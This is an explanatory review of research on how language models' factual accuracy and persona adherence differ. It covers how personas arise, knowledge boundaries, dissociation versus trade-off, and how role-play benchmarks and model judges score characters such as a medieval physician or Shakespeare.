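# Factual accuracy and persona adherence in language models: how they come apart and whether they trade off

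## What do factual accuracy and persona adherence mean, and how can they separate?

A language model's factual accuracy is how well its statements match the real world, whatever role it plays. Persona adherence is how closely its answers fit an assigned persona (a character, a profession or a personality) in voice, values, behaviour and limits of knowledge. A student revising for an exam needs accuracy, while the designer of a fantasy game mostly needs adherence. A museum that lets children question a simulated Galileo needs both, and it is not obvious that it can have both.

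### Where a persona comes from

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from books, speeches, news and forum arguments. Predicting the next line of a speech takes some model of the speaker, so a program that predicts well also learns to imitate speakers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns many characters this way, and that later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Developers can get a crude version of the Assistant without later training by formatting the input as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant and letting the model continue it. To get a better version, they train the model further on conversations, reinforcing helpful and accurate answers and discouraging harmful or wrong ones. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which already has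 a persona.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, located that default persona inside three open models. They wrote system prompts (instructions that the model receives before the conversation) for 275 roles, from gamer to oracle. They asked the models 240 questions in each role and recorded the models' internal activity. In all three models, this activity differed among roles mainly along a scale from fantastical figures, such as bards and ghosts, to sober ones, such as consultants and reviewers. The default assistant was almost at the sober extreme. So a model given no role in its prompt still plays the assistant, though Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties it to that role only loosely.

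Anyone can replace the default persona by writing a different system prompt. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the predominant way to assign a persona, since it needs no training, and distinguishes it from personalisation, where the model adapts to the user's persona. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides assigned personas into demographic types ("a mathematician"), established characters such as Socrates, and profiles built from one individual's data.

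The other way to give a model a persona is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers that the model learns to imitate. Each persona needs its own data and training, but the model seems to portray the character more fully. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of historical personas using both methods. With a system prompt alone, the model identified itself as the character every time, but a second language model acting as judge rated its worldview at only 59 out of 100 for being in character. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per persona raised that rating to 87.

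The default assistant is supposed to be helpful, honest and well informed, so accuracy is part of its character. If it gets the boiling point of water wrong, it fails at both factual accuracy and persona adherence. The difference between the two is therefore rarely noticeable in ordinary use, but it becomes noticeable when a role has requirements besides accuracy.

### Four things called knowledge

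Research on role-play uses the word "knowledge" for four different things, and it is easy to mistake a score on one for a score on another. The simplest is whether a statement is true of the real world, regardless of who is supposed to be speaking.

Role knowledge consists of facts about the character and its world. A model playing Sherlock Holmes should say that he lives in Baker Street, even though Holmes is fictional. *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (2024) calls mistakes about such facts "known knowledge errors" and describes a test that puts one in a question to see whether the character corrects it. For example, if a user tells Holmes that he lives in Oxford Street, he should object.

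The knowledge boundary is the line between what a character could know and what it could not. A better-informed answer can be a worse one if it uses knowledge the character could not have. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) test this in *CHARM* with 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. They ask a historical figure about a modern concept, or a character about somebody outside its own world, and offer five answers, of which the only correct one is declining to answer. An answer that goes beyond the character's knowledge is called a character hallucination, as is one that contradicts the character. *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a framework for interactive fiction, lists staying within the knowledge boundary and sounding right for the character as separate checks under one criterion, fidelity to the character's profile. A medieval peasant who discusses quantum physics fails the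 first check, and one who talks like a duke fails the second because his speech doesn't fit his background.

Persona adherence can also require a character to hold false beliefs, not just lack true ones. A Ptolemaic astronomer, for example, thinks that the Sun goes round the Earth. Sturgeon and colleagues sort their test statements by whether they are true today and whether the persona would endorse them. For Darwin, the claim that a luminiferous aether carries light waves is false but endorsed. Other statements are true and endorsed, true and rejected, or false and rejected. The researchers put modern facts in a separate group because the persona could have no opinion on them.

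### A physician explains the plague

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 prompts to elicit false beliefs from models, one of which is "You are a dogmatic medieval physician." Suppose a model has this as its system prompt and a user asks what causes plague.

The modern answer is the bacterium *Yersinia pestis*, which infected fleas carry, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Plague* (2026). Alexandre Yersin first isolated it in 1894 (Institut Pasteur, *Plague*), so no medieval doctor could have named it. The period answer survives in a report on the epidemic that the medical faculty of the University of Paris wrote for King Philip VI in October 1348. *Medical Care or Disciplinary Discourses?* (Hong and Park, 2017) describes its reasoning. The faculty thought the distant cause lay in the heavens, whose heat drew up moisture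 from deep underground, and the near cause was the hot, damp, toxic air that resulted.

Crossing modern or period content with modern or period voice gives four answers.

| Answer | True of the world? | Shows role knowledge? | Keeps the boundary? | States the false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Modern content, modern voice: "The bacterium *Yersinia pestis* causes plague, and fleas spread it." | Yes | No | No | No |
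| B. Modern content, period voice: "Know, good sir, that *Yersinia pestis*, a creature too small to see, rides upon the flea." | Yes | No | No | No |
| C. Period content, modern voice: "Planetary effects pulled moisture out of the ground and made the air toxic." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D. Period content, period voice: "The heavens, good sir, have drawn foul vapours from the earth, and our air is grown hot and damp." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

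A and B tie for best on truth, and C and D tie for best on each of the other measures. Voice doesn't affect any of these scores, so a measure of persona adherence has to score it separately. When it does, D is the best performance and A is the worst. A grader who averaged truth and voice would pick B because it is correct and charming, even though no physician of 1348 could have given that answer.

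The three role measures agree in the table only because the answers there are simple. "I do not know, and no man does" uses no modern knowledge, but it also shows no role knowledge and states no false belief. "The masters of Paris blame the heavens" is a true report that shows role knowledge, but the speaker does not endorse the doctrine. When von Klinski and colleagues assembled their dataset, they told the language model grading the answers to reject hedges such as "according to", which would let a persona report a belief without holding it. A physician who blames air grown too cold and dry uses no modern knowledge and is wrong about the world, but he also has the Paris doctrine backwards. Benchmarks differ in which of these measures they count, so two benchmarks can score the same answer differently without either being wrong.

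### Single and double dissociation

The term "single dissociation" comes from neuropsychology, the study of how brain injuries affect the mind. It describes a patient who loses one ability and keeps another. The equivalent for language models is one model that scores high on one ability and low on another, such as 90% on a test of facts and 40% on a test of role-play. The role-play test may just be harder, in which case nearly every model would show the same gap, so the gap alone is not enough to conclude that the abilities are separate.

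A double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955, requires two cases with opposite patterns, such as model X beating model Y on facts while Y beats X on role-play. A difference in difficulty between the two tests cannot explain this result, because if a single ability drove both scores, the model with more of it would score higher on both tests, apart from noise.

Han and colleagues found a crossing of this kind between two parts of persona adherence, recognising the boundary of a character's knowledge and keeping to it, rather than between adherence and accuracy. They asked models in role whether the character knew of something beyond that boundary, where the right answer was always no. In separate runs, they asked a concrete question about the same thing, where the right answer was to abstain. GPT-4o recognised the boundary 91.3% of the time but kept to it only 18.9% of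 the time. That gap alone is weak evidence, since a model that always said no would get full marks for recognition. But Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 62.6% and 59.5%, so it was worse than GPT-4o at recognising the boundary and much better at keeping to it.

By the paper's figures, Qwen3-8B abstained in about a fifth of all cases despite failing to recognise the boundary, which looks more like a general readiness to abstain than good role-play. A double dissociation shows that one shared ability can't fully explain two scores, but it doesn't show what else affects them. The two scores could still be strongly correlated across a hundred models, as a general factor of ability would predict, even if some pairs of models ranked in opposite orders on them.

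### Three claims that go by the name of trade-off

Dissociation means only that two scores can diverge. A trade-off is stronger, because it means that raising one score lowers the other. People use "trade-off" for three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

One version of the trade-off claim is that models that are better at playing roles tend to be less accurate on facts. Supporting it requires both scores for a large number of models, and a negative correlation that holds among models of similar size and age. Larger and newer models tend to be better at most things, so a raw correlation mixes general progress with any tension between the two abilities. Even a solid negative correlation wouldn't show that making a given model more convincing as a character reduces its accuracy, because companies that build companion chatbots may simply spend less on factual training.

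The causal claim is that pushing a single model toward a persona lowers its accuracy. Testing this requires asking the same model the same questions with and without the persona, while controlling for everything else that the persona text changes. When Sturgeon and colleagues put biographical facts in a prompt to evoke a historical figure, they also ran versions with neutral facts of the same length and versions with facts shuffled in from other people's lives. For a persona that comes from training, the matching control is a model trained for the same amount on neutral material.

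Such controls matter because small changes to a prompt can shift role-play scores. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested whether characters reveal information that they could not have heard or understood. Each scene was paired with another that differed only in the hidden fact. If the reply changes with the fact, the model has used it. How often replies mention the fact from the other scene shows how often the model guesses. For Gemma-4-31B, changing only the layout of the scene data in the prompt raised the leak of unheard speech from zero to 62 percentage points above the guessing rate. An experimenter who added a persona and rearranged the prompt at the same time could easily mistake an effect of the layout for an effect of the persona.

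The remaining claim is that the two conflict by definition, because the role itself demands a false or withheld answer. *The Oscars of AI Theater*, a separate survey by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a model playing the user's enemy, which plays the role worse the more helpful it is. We can show this kind of conflict without running a model, by using the scoring key to count the test questions on which the right answer for the role differs from the right answer about the world. If their share is *q*, a perfect performer can score at most 1 − *q* on truth. With forty such questions in a hundred, a model that plays the physician perfectly can score at most 60%, however much modern medicine it has stored.

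When a persona is defined as holding false beliefs, a model must give some false answers to stay in character, and this can be mistaken for evidence that adopting a persona makes the model less accurate in general. For example, von Klinski and colleagues ask their physician persona, "Will bleeding a fevered patient leave them weaker, not stronger?" On every question in their final dataset, all three models answer correctly as the default assistant and falsely in role, so accuracy falls from 100% to zero. But the researchers chose questions on which the persona's beliefs conflict with the facts, and kept only those that every model answered falsely in character. That selection suits their purpose of testing lie detectors, but the resulting drop doesn't measure how much a persona reduces accuracy in general. A test of that would ask the physician questions on which he and a modern doctor should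 agree, such as whether seven eights are fifty-six. If accuracy fell on those questions, the physician's false beliefs could not explain it.

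## How do benchmarks score the two?

Researchers usually measure factual accuracy by giving a model ordinary test questions and no role to play. A common choice is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects. For persona adherence, they use role-play benchmarks, most of which also score some kind of knowledge. A high knowledge score on these benchmarks can mean that a model remembers a character's biography, makes good use of a profile in its prompt, or even refuses a question it could have answered correctly. The score rarely measures whether a statement is true of the world.

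### From word overlap to trained graders

*RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoleBench, one of the first large role-play benchmarks, with 168,093 samples for 100 characters. Answers are graded with Rouge-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording reappears in the same order in the model's answer. Each model gets three Rouge-L scores, for imitating the character's speaking style, answering accurately and showing role-specific knowledge. In one sample, a user asks Hannibal Lecter for the length of a list of three fruits, and the reference answer begins "Three, my dear." A plain "Three" would be just as correct but would share few words with the reference.

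In the English results, RoleGPT, which is GPT-4 with a role-play prompt, scored higher on style (57.6 to 37.5), while RoleLLaMA2, an open model that the team fine-tuned on RoleBench, scored higher on role knowledge (48.8 to 32.3). This apparent double dissociation is weak evidence about the models' abilities, because each model had an advantage in matching the reference wording on the test where it scored higher. RoleGPT had written the in-character reference answers to general questions, and RoleLLaMA2 had trained on role-knowledge answers from the same source as the references.

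CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark that Tu and colleagues published in 2024, replaced word overlap with a trained grader. As *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (Peng and Chen, 2026) describes it, the model under test receives a character's profile and a dialogue to continue, and the grader, a second model, scores its reply from 1 to 5. Three of the scores for fidelity to the character concern knowledge: whether the reply shows any (exposure), whether that knowledge is correct (accuracy), and whether the reply avoids knowledge the character should not have (hallucination). Two more cover the character's behaviour and way of speaking. A curt reply can score low on exposure even if it contains no errors and matches the character's way of speaking.

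### A separate test for each ability

Most replies in an open conversation reveal only one or two things about a character, so they are hard to grade on a dozen qualities. In *CHARACTERBENCH*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues therefore wrote different questions for each of 11 dimensions. For fact accuracy, they used only celebrities. They split each celebrity's profile in two, gave the model the short part, and asked about something in the rest, so the model had to answer from parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights. Because the characters are real people, this is one of the few benchmark scores for which role knowledge and factual accuracy are the same thing.

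To test another dimension, the knowledge boundary, CharacterBench might have the user ask a character from 17th-century England whether they are familiar with computers. For one part of the behaviour test, the researchers replaced the behaviour description in a profile with one of 130 new ones, so a model can't pass that part by remembering how the character usually acts.

*RoleMRC* (Lu, Li et al., 2025) automatically sets the boundary of what a character knows. It matches about 10,000 invented characters with questions and passages from a reading-comprehension dataset, then treats the question most similar to a character's profile as inside the character's knowledge and the least similar as outside it. GPT-4 Turbo judges, yes or no, whether the model answers the first and declines the second. For Jessica Thompson, a local business owner, the outside question was how to convert Fahrenheit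 to Celsius, though many business owners can do this. The boundary therefore reflects a character's usual subject matter more than what such a person could know.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned by Lu and colleagues scored 97.00% on role style and 74.67% on the knowledge boundary. This gap alone doesn't show that the two abilities are separate, because the boundary test may simply be harder. When Lu and colleagues scaled down some of the model's neurons by one part in a million, the boundary score rose to 77.33% and the style score fell to 94.50%. They attribute the gains to the adjustment, but a change that small may just have flipped a few borderline answers.

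Single replies can't show whether a model keeps a role up. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DMT-RoleBench*, had GPT-4 Turbo play the user over several rounds, while a fine-tuned judge labelled each round good or bad on metrics taken largely from CharacterEval. On most metrics, one bad round fails every later round too, because a disappointed user would probably leave. The score for a dialogue of *T* rounds is

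(1/*T*) × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_T),

where *p*ₜ is 1 if every round up to *t* was good and 0 otherwise. In a four-round dialogue with one bad round, the second, the terms are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 25%. For knowledge exposure the rule is much more lenient, and *p*ₜ is 1 if any round up to *t* was good. A dialogue in which only the second round showed knowledge gets 0, 1, 1 and 1, or 75%. A model's percentages on the two kinds of metric are therefore not comparable with each other.

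Wang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, went furthest in separating the abilities. Their framework, MREval, divides role-play into four of them and gives each two scores from 1 to 10. For the first three, the researchers change one part of the prompt and compare the replies:

- **Anchoring** is sticking to the persona as described. The researchers replace the character's name and other identifying details with aliases. The reply should stay much the same, and should still resemble what the character says in the book.
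- **Selecting**, also called recalling, is using the right part of the profile for the situation. The researchers remove the descriptions of how the character behaves in particular situations, or reverse them, and check how much the reply depends on them.
- **Bounding** is staying within the character's knowledge. The last question in the dialogue becomes one about a later event in the plot, or about something outside the character's world. One score covers whether the model gives the forbidden answer away, and the other covers how well it handles the question.
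- **Enacting** is turning all this into speech. The researchers grade a sample of the same replies again, for coherence and naturalness.

MREval therefore tests how a model uses a profile it is given, not whether its statements are factually accurate.

The same team devised MRPrompt, a prompting method that arranges the profile by traits and situations and tells the model to go through the four steps in order. It raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 7.95 to 8.12, about level with the much larger GLM-4.7 on a plain prompt (8.11). Wang and colleagues ran each condition once, so a difference of a hundredth of a point between two models means very little. Some of Qwen3-8B's separate scores fell with MRPrompt, including its English score for choosing the right part of the profile (from 8.03 to 7.56) and its Chinese score for handling forbidden questions (from 7.36 to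 7.07).

### Two test items and their scoring rules

*Role-Playing Evaluation for Large Language Models* (El Boudouri, Nuninger and colleagues, 2025) presents RPEval, a benchmark whose questions a program can score without a judge. Two of its items show how differently a knowledge dimension and a persona dimension can work.

In the knowledge item, the model plays Ilya Petrov, a reclusive monk in a Russian monastery in 1125. Another character asks him who directed the film *Inception*. A keyword filter scores the reply 1 if it contains no knowledge from outside his world and 0 if it does. GPT-4o answered in a suitably monkish voice that it was Christopher Nolan, which is true but scores 0 because the monk couldn't have known it. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the monk ask what this "Inception" was. But the rule can't distinguish a model that withholds the director's name from one that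 couldn't supply it.

In the persona item, the model plays Amy, who longs for a lasting relationship and hides her envy when friends find one. A friend who has just got engaged tells Amy the news. The model has to label its reply with one of 13 emotions, and it scores 1 only if it picks the expected label, jealousy. The expected labels came from volunteers who played the characters online, and the researchers kept a label only if more than 55% of the votes agreed. The wording of the reply isn't scored, so a stiff reply with the right label still scores 1.

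GPT-4o scored only 5.81% on the knowledge-boundary items, against 48.13% for Llama 3.2 1B. On yes-or-no questions about what a character would decide or think right, GPT-4o scored 71.41% and Llama 29.59%. With 241 boundary items, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance difference) is about 3.6 percentage points, so the 42-point gap there is not due to chance. GPT-4o's lead on the yes-or-no questions is less reliable. Random guessing would score about 50%, so Llama's 29.59% suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the third model that El Boudouri and colleagues tested, scored higher than the other two on both measures.

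The scores of all seven benchmarks can be sorted by what they measure:

| What is measured | Scores that count it |
|---|---|
| Truth about the real world | RoleBench answer accuracy; CharacterBench fact accuracy, for real people only |
| Role knowledge | RoleBench role-specific knowledge; CharacterBench fact accuracy; knowledge exposure and accuracy in CharacterEval and DMT-RoleBench |
| Knowledge boundary | CharacterBench boundary consistency; RoleMRC knowledge boundary; RPEval in-character consistency; MREval bounding; knowledge hallucination in CharacterEval and DMT-RoleBench |
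| Voice and behaviour | RoleBench style; CharacterEval behaviour and utterance; CharacterBench behaviour consistency; RoleMRC role style; DMT-RoleBench personality trait; MREval enacting |
| Identity, feelings and values | CharacterBench attribute consistency; RPEval emotion, decisions and moral alignment; MREval anchoring |
| Holding the character's false beliefs | No score of its own |

### High on persona, low on facts

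Of the 18 models CharacterBench tested in Chinese, Llama3-70B came second on persona but 14th on fact accuracy. The persona score is the average of the scores for attributes and behaviour.

| Model | Persona, Chinese | Fact accuracy, Chinese | Persona, English | Fact accuracy, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.10 | 2.69 | 4.12 | 2.50 |
| Llama3-70B | 4.09 | 2.38 | 4.05 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2-72B | 3.91 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 2.59 |
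| Qwen1.5-14B | 3.73 | 2.85 | 3.71 | 2.35 |

In Chinese, Llama3-70B scored 0.36 higher than the much smaller Qwen1.5-14B on persona and 0.47 lower on fact accuracy. Zhou and colleagues give no error bars, but the number of questions limits the sampling error. Each dimension has 250 test items. Even if every answer scored either 0 or 5, the largest possible spread, the standard error of the difference in fact accuracy would be about 0.22, less than half the observed gap. Persona combines four sets of questions, so the standard error there is at most about 0.11, less than a third of the gap. Real scores are less spread out, so sampling error is even less likely to explain either gap. However, a contrast this striking is more likely to turn up by chance among 18 models than between two chosen in advance.

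A fine-tuned judge model, CharacterJudge, graded the answers, which adds a source of error besides sampling. In Chinese, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.92 for fact accuracy, but only at 0.62 to 0.80 for the four persona columns. Its persona scores could therefore be biased towards some models' style of role-play without the researchers noticing.

The bigger problem is that the two models' reversal in ranking disappears in English, where their scores for factual accuracy are almost equal. The celebrity profiles drew on Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia, and the English questions are translations of the Chinese ones. The gap in Chinese is probably real, but it may reflect how well each model recalls facts in Chinese more than a general split between knowledge and role-play. In English, Qwen2-72B still leads Llama3-70B on facts while trailing it on persona, but its lead on facts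 is only 0.21, which is within the worst-case error.

A second example, from DMT-RoleBench, depends on which measure of knowledge one uses. GLM came second of seven models on knowledge exposure, with 97.92%, and last on role embodying, with 64.18%. A model loses marks for role embodying when it reveals that it is an AI or talks about its character in the third person. Doubao, which was specially trained for role-play, had the opposite pattern, with the lowest knowledge exposure (94.53%) and the highest role embodying (99.49%). But on knowledge accuracy Doubao came first, with 79.06%, and GLM last, with 67.81%. GLM brought up its character's knowledge slightly more often than Doubao but got it right less often, so its higher exposure score does not make it the better-informed model. Yuan and colleagues report no error bars either, and all seven models score within about five points of each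 other on knowledge exposure because it is scored leniently.

### Judges that can't tell who is speaking

A judge grading a portrayal of Elizabeth Bennet needs some sense of which lines could be hers. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models have that sense. It uses two-turn exchanges from novels, from screenplays, and from videos in which experts explain a subject at five levels of difficulty. The model is told who speaks first and has to pick the second speaker from four or five candidates, each with a profile. For the novels and screenplays, the wrong candidates are the characters whose profiles most resemble the correct speaker's.

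The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 68.8%, and most models scored between 40% and 60%. Human participants scored 90.8%. Fine-tuning on role-play data did not raise models' scores and sometimes lowered them. Models trained to reason at length did better than the rest.

These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers threw out every exchange on which another model, Qwen-max, was more than 50% confident in the right answer, which cut over 110,000 items to 28,565. Keeping only the items that one model finds hard lowers the scores of similar models more than those of people. A judge in a role-play benchmark is also usually told which character is speaking, so it doesn't have to identify the speaker. But a judge that can't tell two similar characters apart by their words will still struggle to assess whether a reply sounds like one of them, as a style score requires. Newer models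 may well do better, but the published scores came from judges such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1-mini, which date from 2025 or earlier.

A judge can also rank replies sensibly and still distort comparisons between abilities. For MREval, GPT-4.1-mini graded the replies, and the researchers rescaled its scores to match those of a single human rater. On English replies to forbidden questions, the judge's scores correlated only loosely with the human's (0.53), and rescaling shrank every difference to 28% of its original size. After rescaling, moving from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-8B with a plain prompt raised this score by 0.43 points and the score for natural speech in English by 2.22. Before rescaling, the gains were 1.56 and 2.75. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models improve less at respecting boundaries than at speaking naturally. The original scores also show a smaller gain for respecting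 boundaries, but the difference between the two gains is much smaller.

### Famous names

A model told to play Harry Potter may do well because it was trained on the books, regardless of the profile in its prompt. To remove this advantage, Peng and Chen replaced the character's name with a placeholder throughout the prompt, then restored it in the replies before grading. On CharacterEval, GPT-4o's average for fidelity to the character fell from 2.884 to 2.792 on the five-point scale, a statistically significant drop. Gemini 2.0 Flash (3.251 to 3.229) and Llama 3.1 405B (2.907 to 2.913) showed no significant drop. On a second benchmark, where a judge compared replies in pairs, those written with the name won more often than those written without it.

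GPT-4o's score fell most on behaviour, from 2.839 to 2.607, and also fell significantly on manner of speech. Its three knowledge scores fell too, but those drops could be due to chance. For this model, the character's name seems to have helped more with mannerisms than with facts. The experiment may understate how much models rely on memory, because the names of other characters stayed in the prompt. For example, a boy whose friends are called Ron and Hermione is easy to identify without his name. MREval's anchoring test is stricter because its aliases also cover details that would give the story away.

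*Fame Fades, Nature Remains* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) separates two parts of a character's identity. Parametric identity is what a model already knows about the character from pretraining, and attributive identity is the character's described properties, such as personality, morals and relationships. The researchers wrote profiles for 109 famous characters and 102 invented ones, using the same 38 fields. Only the famous characters had a parametric identity.

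In single-question interviews, all five models tested did better with famous characters than with invented ones. Qwen3-235B averaged 4.63 out of 5 for famous characters and 4.45 for invented ones. In scenes of 18 turns with three characters, most of the differences were not significant, and GPT-oss-20B did considerably better with invented characters. The advantage of famous characters shrank as the researchers lengthened the scenes from 6 to 24 turns, which they attribute to models relying more and more on the conversation so far. A benchmark of single replies about famous characters will therefore tend to overstate how well a model would do in a long game with a character a user has made up.

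Memory may also have affected the grading, because the judge, GPT-4o, presumably learned about the famous characters in training too. It could have recognised a good portrayal of the Joker more readily than a good portrayal of an unfamiliar character. The famous characters' profiles were also longer, averaging 772 words against 653 for the others. Among character attributes, Jun and colleagues found that personality traits made little difference to the scores, but that models did much worse with characters who had bad morals or hostile relationships.

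### One judge, many scores

When one judge scores several qualities of the same reply, a good impression of one may raise the scores for the others. Psychologists call this the halo effect. A judge who enjoys the physician's period English might also give his medicine a higher accuracy score. One could test for this with the two modern answers about plague in the previous section, which have the same content in different voices. If a judge gave them different accuracy scores, the voice would be influencing the judgment.

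Some designs reduce the risk. CharacterBench has different questions and a separate grading instruction for each dimension, MREval has a separate judging prompt for each metric, and RPEval has no judge. A halo would also tend to make a model's scores more similar, so differences between its abilities would be harder to see. If a model scores well on voice and badly on knowledge despite a halo, the true gap is probably larger. But if all its scores are similar, the cause could be either a general ability or a lenient judge.

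The MREval results show little sign of a strong halo effect. Across 1,470 English cases, bounding scores correlated at only about 0.1 with each of the anchoring, selecting and enacting scores, and the highest correlation, between anchoring and enacting, was 0.35. If a single overall impression had driven GPT-4.1-mini's grading, all of these correlations should have been higher. But noisy scores can also produce low correlations, and GPT-4.1-mini's weak agreement with the human rater on forbidden questions suggests that the bounding scores are quite noisy.

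## Can a model know the facts and still fail the role?

When a model playing Shakespeare names the inventor of the telephone, it may have failed to infer that Shakespeare couldn't know this, or it may have inferred it and answered anyway. Two experiments from autumn 2026 can distinguish these cases. In both, most models could state the limits of a character's knowledge, but many still exceeded those limits when speaking as the character.

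### Shakespeare and the chess prodigy

In CHARM, Han and colleagues test in separate runs whether a model recognises a boundary and whether it keeps to it. One awareness question asks Shakespeare whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the drama *The Queen's Gambit*. The matching compliance question asks him who taught her to play. Its five options are the true answer (Mr. Shaibel, the custodian at her orphanage), three false answers and "I cannot answer that question", which is the correct choice.

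Half of the 40 characters are historical. The researchers ask each historical character about 30 modern things, such as smartphones, and about the four modern characters from the same cultural region. They sort each pair of answers into one of four cells.

| | Declines to give the detail | Gives an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Says the character doesn't know | Consistent | Compliance gap |
| Says the character does know | Incidental refusal | Recognition failure |

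Both cells on the right describe character hallucinations. The error is a compliance gap if the model recognised the boundary but crossed it anyway, and a recognition failure if it didn't recognise the boundary.

| Model | Recognises the boundary | Declines | Compliance gap | Recognition failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 33.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 24.7% | 15.8% |
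| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 37.4% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 52.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 72.1% | 8.9% |

Every model had more compliance gaps than recognition failures, and GPT-4o had eight times as many. Even Gemini 3.5 Flash, which declined most often, answered about a third of the questions after recognising that the character couldn't know the answer. The first column covers 680 awareness questions and the others cover 1,332 compliance questions, so subtracting one column from another won't give the two missing cells.

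A compliance gap doesn't prove that the model let stored knowledge out, because three of the four wrong options are also false. Han and colleagues therefore looked at the questions about modern characters and picked out the cases where the model recognised the boundary but chose the true answer. They put each of those questions to the model again, this time in the role of the modern character. If Beth Harmon can say who taught her chess, the model has the fact in its weights, and the researchers count Shakespeare's answer as a parametric override. The formula is

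override rate = (boundary recognised, true answer as Shakespeare, true answer as Harmon) ÷ (boundary recognised, true answer as Shakespeare).

As a control, they asked the questions without a role, to check whether playing Harmon had affected the answers. The first column of numbers below is calculated from the published rates. The two percentages are shares of the true answers in the second column.

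| Model | Recognised the boundary but didn't decline | Chose the true answer | Also right as the modern character (override rate) | Also right with no role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 571 | 60 | 78.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 643 | 519 | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 407 | 388 | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 446 | 243 | 87.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 390 | 234 | 80.8% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 220 | 101 | 50.5% | 64.4% |

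Stored knowledge explains most of the lapses by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but few of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o chose the true answer in only 60 of about 571 lapses, while picking at random among the four wrong options would have produced about 143. It may have been choosing whatever Shakespeare would be likely to guess, which is still a failure to decline but isn't a leak. The two checks can't show whether it was, because they cover only the 60 questions that GPT-4o answered truthfully in the role. The evidence for Qwen3-8B is also weak. It passed both checks on 30 of its 101 questions, and about 33 would be expected if the results of the two checks were unrelated.

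GPT-5.5 had a compliance gap on 87.8% of the questions about modern characters but only 4.5% of those about modern things. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 55.6% and 6.8%. Han and colleagues suggest that specific facts about a person are harder to suppress than general concepts. But the questions also differ in form. "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?" is addressed to Shakespeare, whereas the question about Harmon's teacher reads like a quiz question, and a model may treat it as one.

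The researchers also found larger gaps for English-speaking, Spanish and Chinese characters (around half of all questions, averaged over the models) than for Indonesian and Korean ones (under 40%). They think models have learned more about the well-documented characters and so have more knowledge to suppress. This is plausible, but the gaps include false answers as well as true ones, and the models differed a lot within each region.

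GPT-4o declined to answer far more often when the two questions came in the same conversation. After answering that Shakespeare didn't know Harmon, it usually declined to say who had taught her. On the questions about modern characters, the share it declined rose from 10.4% to 80.6%. Han and colleagues prefer the separate runs because, in a shared conversation, the model may only be staying consistent with its previous "No". Still, the result shows that GPT-4o can withhold these answers.

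### Speech the character couldn't hear

The facts in CHARM come from the model's weights, but in a game or simulation, the secret is often in the prompt. The program records who is present and what each character can perceive, and passes all of it to the model. Zhang tested whether models keep such secrets, using 480 scenes, each paired with a matching scene that has a different hidden fact.

In one pair of prompts, the model plays Mira Sen, a volunteer in an invented coastal district. In the first prompt, someone called Alex says, "The glove is in the church," and a flag marks the remark as inaudible to Mira. The second prompt is identical except that Alex says the broom is in the stairwell. A companion then asks Mira what she has learned about the item and its location.

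A reply uses the target if it names the object or place in its own version, and uses the foil if it names the object or place in the twin. The measure of leakage is

net use = share of replies using the target − share using the foil,

averaged over both versions. Subtracting the foil removes lucky guesses:

| What Mira does | Glove version | Broom version | Average net use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats whatever Alex said | 1 − 0 | 1 − 0 | 100 points |
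| Always guesses "the church" | 1 − 0 | 0 − 1 | 0 points |
| Says she heard nothing | 0 − 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 points |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model (one anyone can download and run), repeated Alex's remark in both versions. In the glove version, its Mira said, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church," and added that he hadn't been speaking to her. In a separate run, the model correctly answered that Mira had not heard him.

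Zhang first tested 11 open-weight models on 288 scenes with characters from a role-playing game. Average net use was 66.7 percentage points when the speech was in a language not on the character's list of languages, and 72.2 points when it was in English but marked as inaudible. Every model was above 45 points in both conditions. Replacing the speech with noise of the same form reduced mentions of the hidden fact to 0.3%, so the models were getting the fact from the speech.

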